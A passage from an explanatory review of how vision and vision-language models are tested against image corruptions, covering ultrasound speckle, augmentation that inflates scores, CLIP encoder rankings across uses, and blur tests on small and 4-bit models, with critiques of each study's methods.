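$$A = \left|\sum_{k} a_k\, e^{i\varphi_k}\right|$$

where $a_k$ is the strength of echo k and $\varphi_k$ is its phase, meaning its position in the wave's cycle. Where the phases happen to agree, the echoes reinforce each other and the region looks bright. Where they disagree, the echoes cancel and it looks dark. With many echoes in random phases, the standard deviation of the intensity A² equals its mean, so tissue that reflects twice as much also has grain twice as strong. This is the physical basis for making speckle noise proportional to brightness.

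Ordinary photographs don't develop speckle this way, because daylight mixes many wavelengths and phases and the interference averages out. Adding speckle to a photograph is a convenient test, but it doesn't imitate any process in the camera.

Real ultrasound speckle also has a different texture from the pixel-by-pixel noise in ImageNet-C. It forms blobs whose size depends on the scanner's resolution, and shrinking the image weakens a blob several pixels wide much less than it weakens pixel-by-pixel noise. *US-JEPA* (2026), which introduces image encoders for ultrasound, therefore tests them with speckle that is correlated between neighbouring pixels. On one dataset, severe speckle lowered performance by 0.6% for its main model and by 25% and 44.1% for two earlier ultrasound models, so encoders made for the same kind of scan can differ greatly in robustness.

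Ultrasound scanners display the logarithm of the echo strength. Since log(ms) = log m + log s, a disturbance s that multiplies the echo strength m becomes an added term on the screen, equally strong in bright and dark tissue. Applying the ImageNet-C formula to a saved scan instead makes bright tissue grainier than dark tissue. The saved scan also already contains speckle, so the test measures the effect of extra grain on a model that was never trained on speckle-free images. For all these reasons, good performance on speckled photographs is weak evidence about performance on ultrasound.

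Even when the corruptions are realistic, training on the same kinds used in the test can still inflate robustness scores. Di Salvo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with their own corruptions as augmentation. The average area under the curve, a score of how well a model separates classes, rose from 84.1 to 93.3 on corrupted images. When they kept the tested family of corruptions out of training, it rose only to 88.1, barely above the 88.0 from RandAugment, a generic augmentation method. More than half the gain therefore came from training on the same family of corruptions used in the test.

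After fine-tuning on the medical datasets, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had lower balanced accuracy on corrupted images than AlexNet (56.2% against 62.9%), the reverse of their order on ImageNet-C. A ViT-B/16 did best, at 72.0%.

### Choosing corruptions for each use

In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to choose the corruptions. They gave it a description of a use, such as satellite imaging, and a fixed list of possible alterations. They repeated the request ten times for each use and kept the alterations picked in a majority of the responses. GPT-4o picked brightness and contrast for every use, clouds for satellite images and warped grids for factory parts, and it never picked rain for medical scans. But the list omits JPEG compression and speckle noise, so a nature reserve that relied on it would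 miss the main fault in its pictures.

They then tested zero-shot CLIP encoders on six uses. The scores are mean corruption errors relative to a ViT-L/14, which scores 1.00. Lower scores are better.

| Encoder | Driving | Food | Factory parts | Medical scans | Faces | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
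| ViT-B/32 | 0.84 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The ranking of the seven encoders tested changes a lot between uses. ViT-B/32 is the best for driving and the worst for factory parts, while ResNet-101 is the worst for driving and the second best for factory parts. Much of this reflects accuracy on clean images, though. Corruption lowers ViT-B/32's accuracy on driving images more than six times as much as the baseline's, but ViT-B/32 still comes out ahead because it gets 82% of the clean images right and the baseline gets 69%.

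Koddenbrock and colleagues name a ViT-L/14 with the QuickGELU activation function as the most robust encoder overall, with the lowest error on four of the six uses. The comparison looks doubtful because OpenAI released only one ViT-L/14 for 224-pixel images, so this model and the baseline may be the same weights run with two different activation functions, one of them wrong. If so, the gap between them measures the effect of loading a model incorrectly, and the poor baseline would distort the other scores as well.

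Their measure that needs no labels is more useful to the reserve. For most encoders and uses, the more often corruption changed a model's answers, the less accurate the model was, with correlations between −0.75 and −1.00 among the CLIP encoders. The reserve could therefore compress its unlabelled pictures at several qualities and count the changed answers to see roughly where accuracy starts to fall.

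### Smaller and less precise models

Newer systems that describe images in words often run on phones and other small devices, so developers shrink them or store their weights less precisely. Erol compared two such systems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, and SmolVLM2-500M has about 0.5 billion, stored in 16 bits each. Neither uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder, and Erol did not fine-tune either one.

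Erol sorted their wrong answers into three main categories. Object blindness means missing an obvious object. Semantic drift means recognising the object but getting its colour, action or another detail wrong. Prior bias means giving an answer that fits a typical scene of that kind but not the picture shown. GPT-4o labelled 100 failures for each model and dataset.

| Failures | Object blindness | Semantic drift | Prior bias |
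|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2, VQAv2 questions | 26.4% | 69.4% | 4.2% |
| Qwen, VQAv2 questions | 27.8% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| SmolVLM2, captions | 46.6% | 53.4% | 0% |
| Qwen, captions | 17.2% | 82.8% | 0% |

The percentages leave out spatial errors and failures that fit no category. GPT-4o was given only the text, so it could not check whether an object was visible. The failures also appear to come from clean images, so they suggest how the systems fail in general, but corruption might produce a different mixture.

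The corruption test used Gaussian blur with σ = 2 on 100 images that both systems had answered correctly. Both then got 97 right. Erol repeated the test with other versions of Qwen to separate size from precision:

| Model | Precision | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2, 0.5 billion | 16-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 16-bit | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16-bit | 97% | 97% |
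| Qwen, 7 billion | 4-bit | 100% | 97% |

Erol reads this as a sign that 4-bit storage makes a model more sensitive to blur and that a larger model is more robust, but calls both effects only directional. Even that may be too strong a conclusion. Each percentage point is one image, and the way the images were chosen puts the 4-bit model at a disadvantage. The test included only images that the 4-bit model had answered correctly when clean, so its score could only stay the same or fall. The 16-bit version started with three mistakes, so its score could also rise. A fair comparison would choose the images without looking at either model's answers.

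None of these comparisons can replace a test of fine-tuning. Chen, Gu and colleagues varied the adaptation method but kept the image encoder's architecture fixed, while Erol varied model size and precision without fine-tuning. A team that fine-tunes CLIP and then stores it in 4 bits needs to test both the original and fine-tuned models at both precisions, on the same corrupted images, to separate the two effects. Suppose the original model scores 50% at 16-bit precision and 48% at 4-bit, and the fine-tuned model scores 70% and 61%. Fine-tuning raises the 16-bit score by 20 points, while 4-bit storage lowers the original model's score by 2 points and the fine-tuned model's by 9. If the team had only the original model's 16-bit score and the fine-tuned model's 4-bit score, it would see a gain of 11 points and might blame the fine-tuning method for the loss caused by 4-bit storage.
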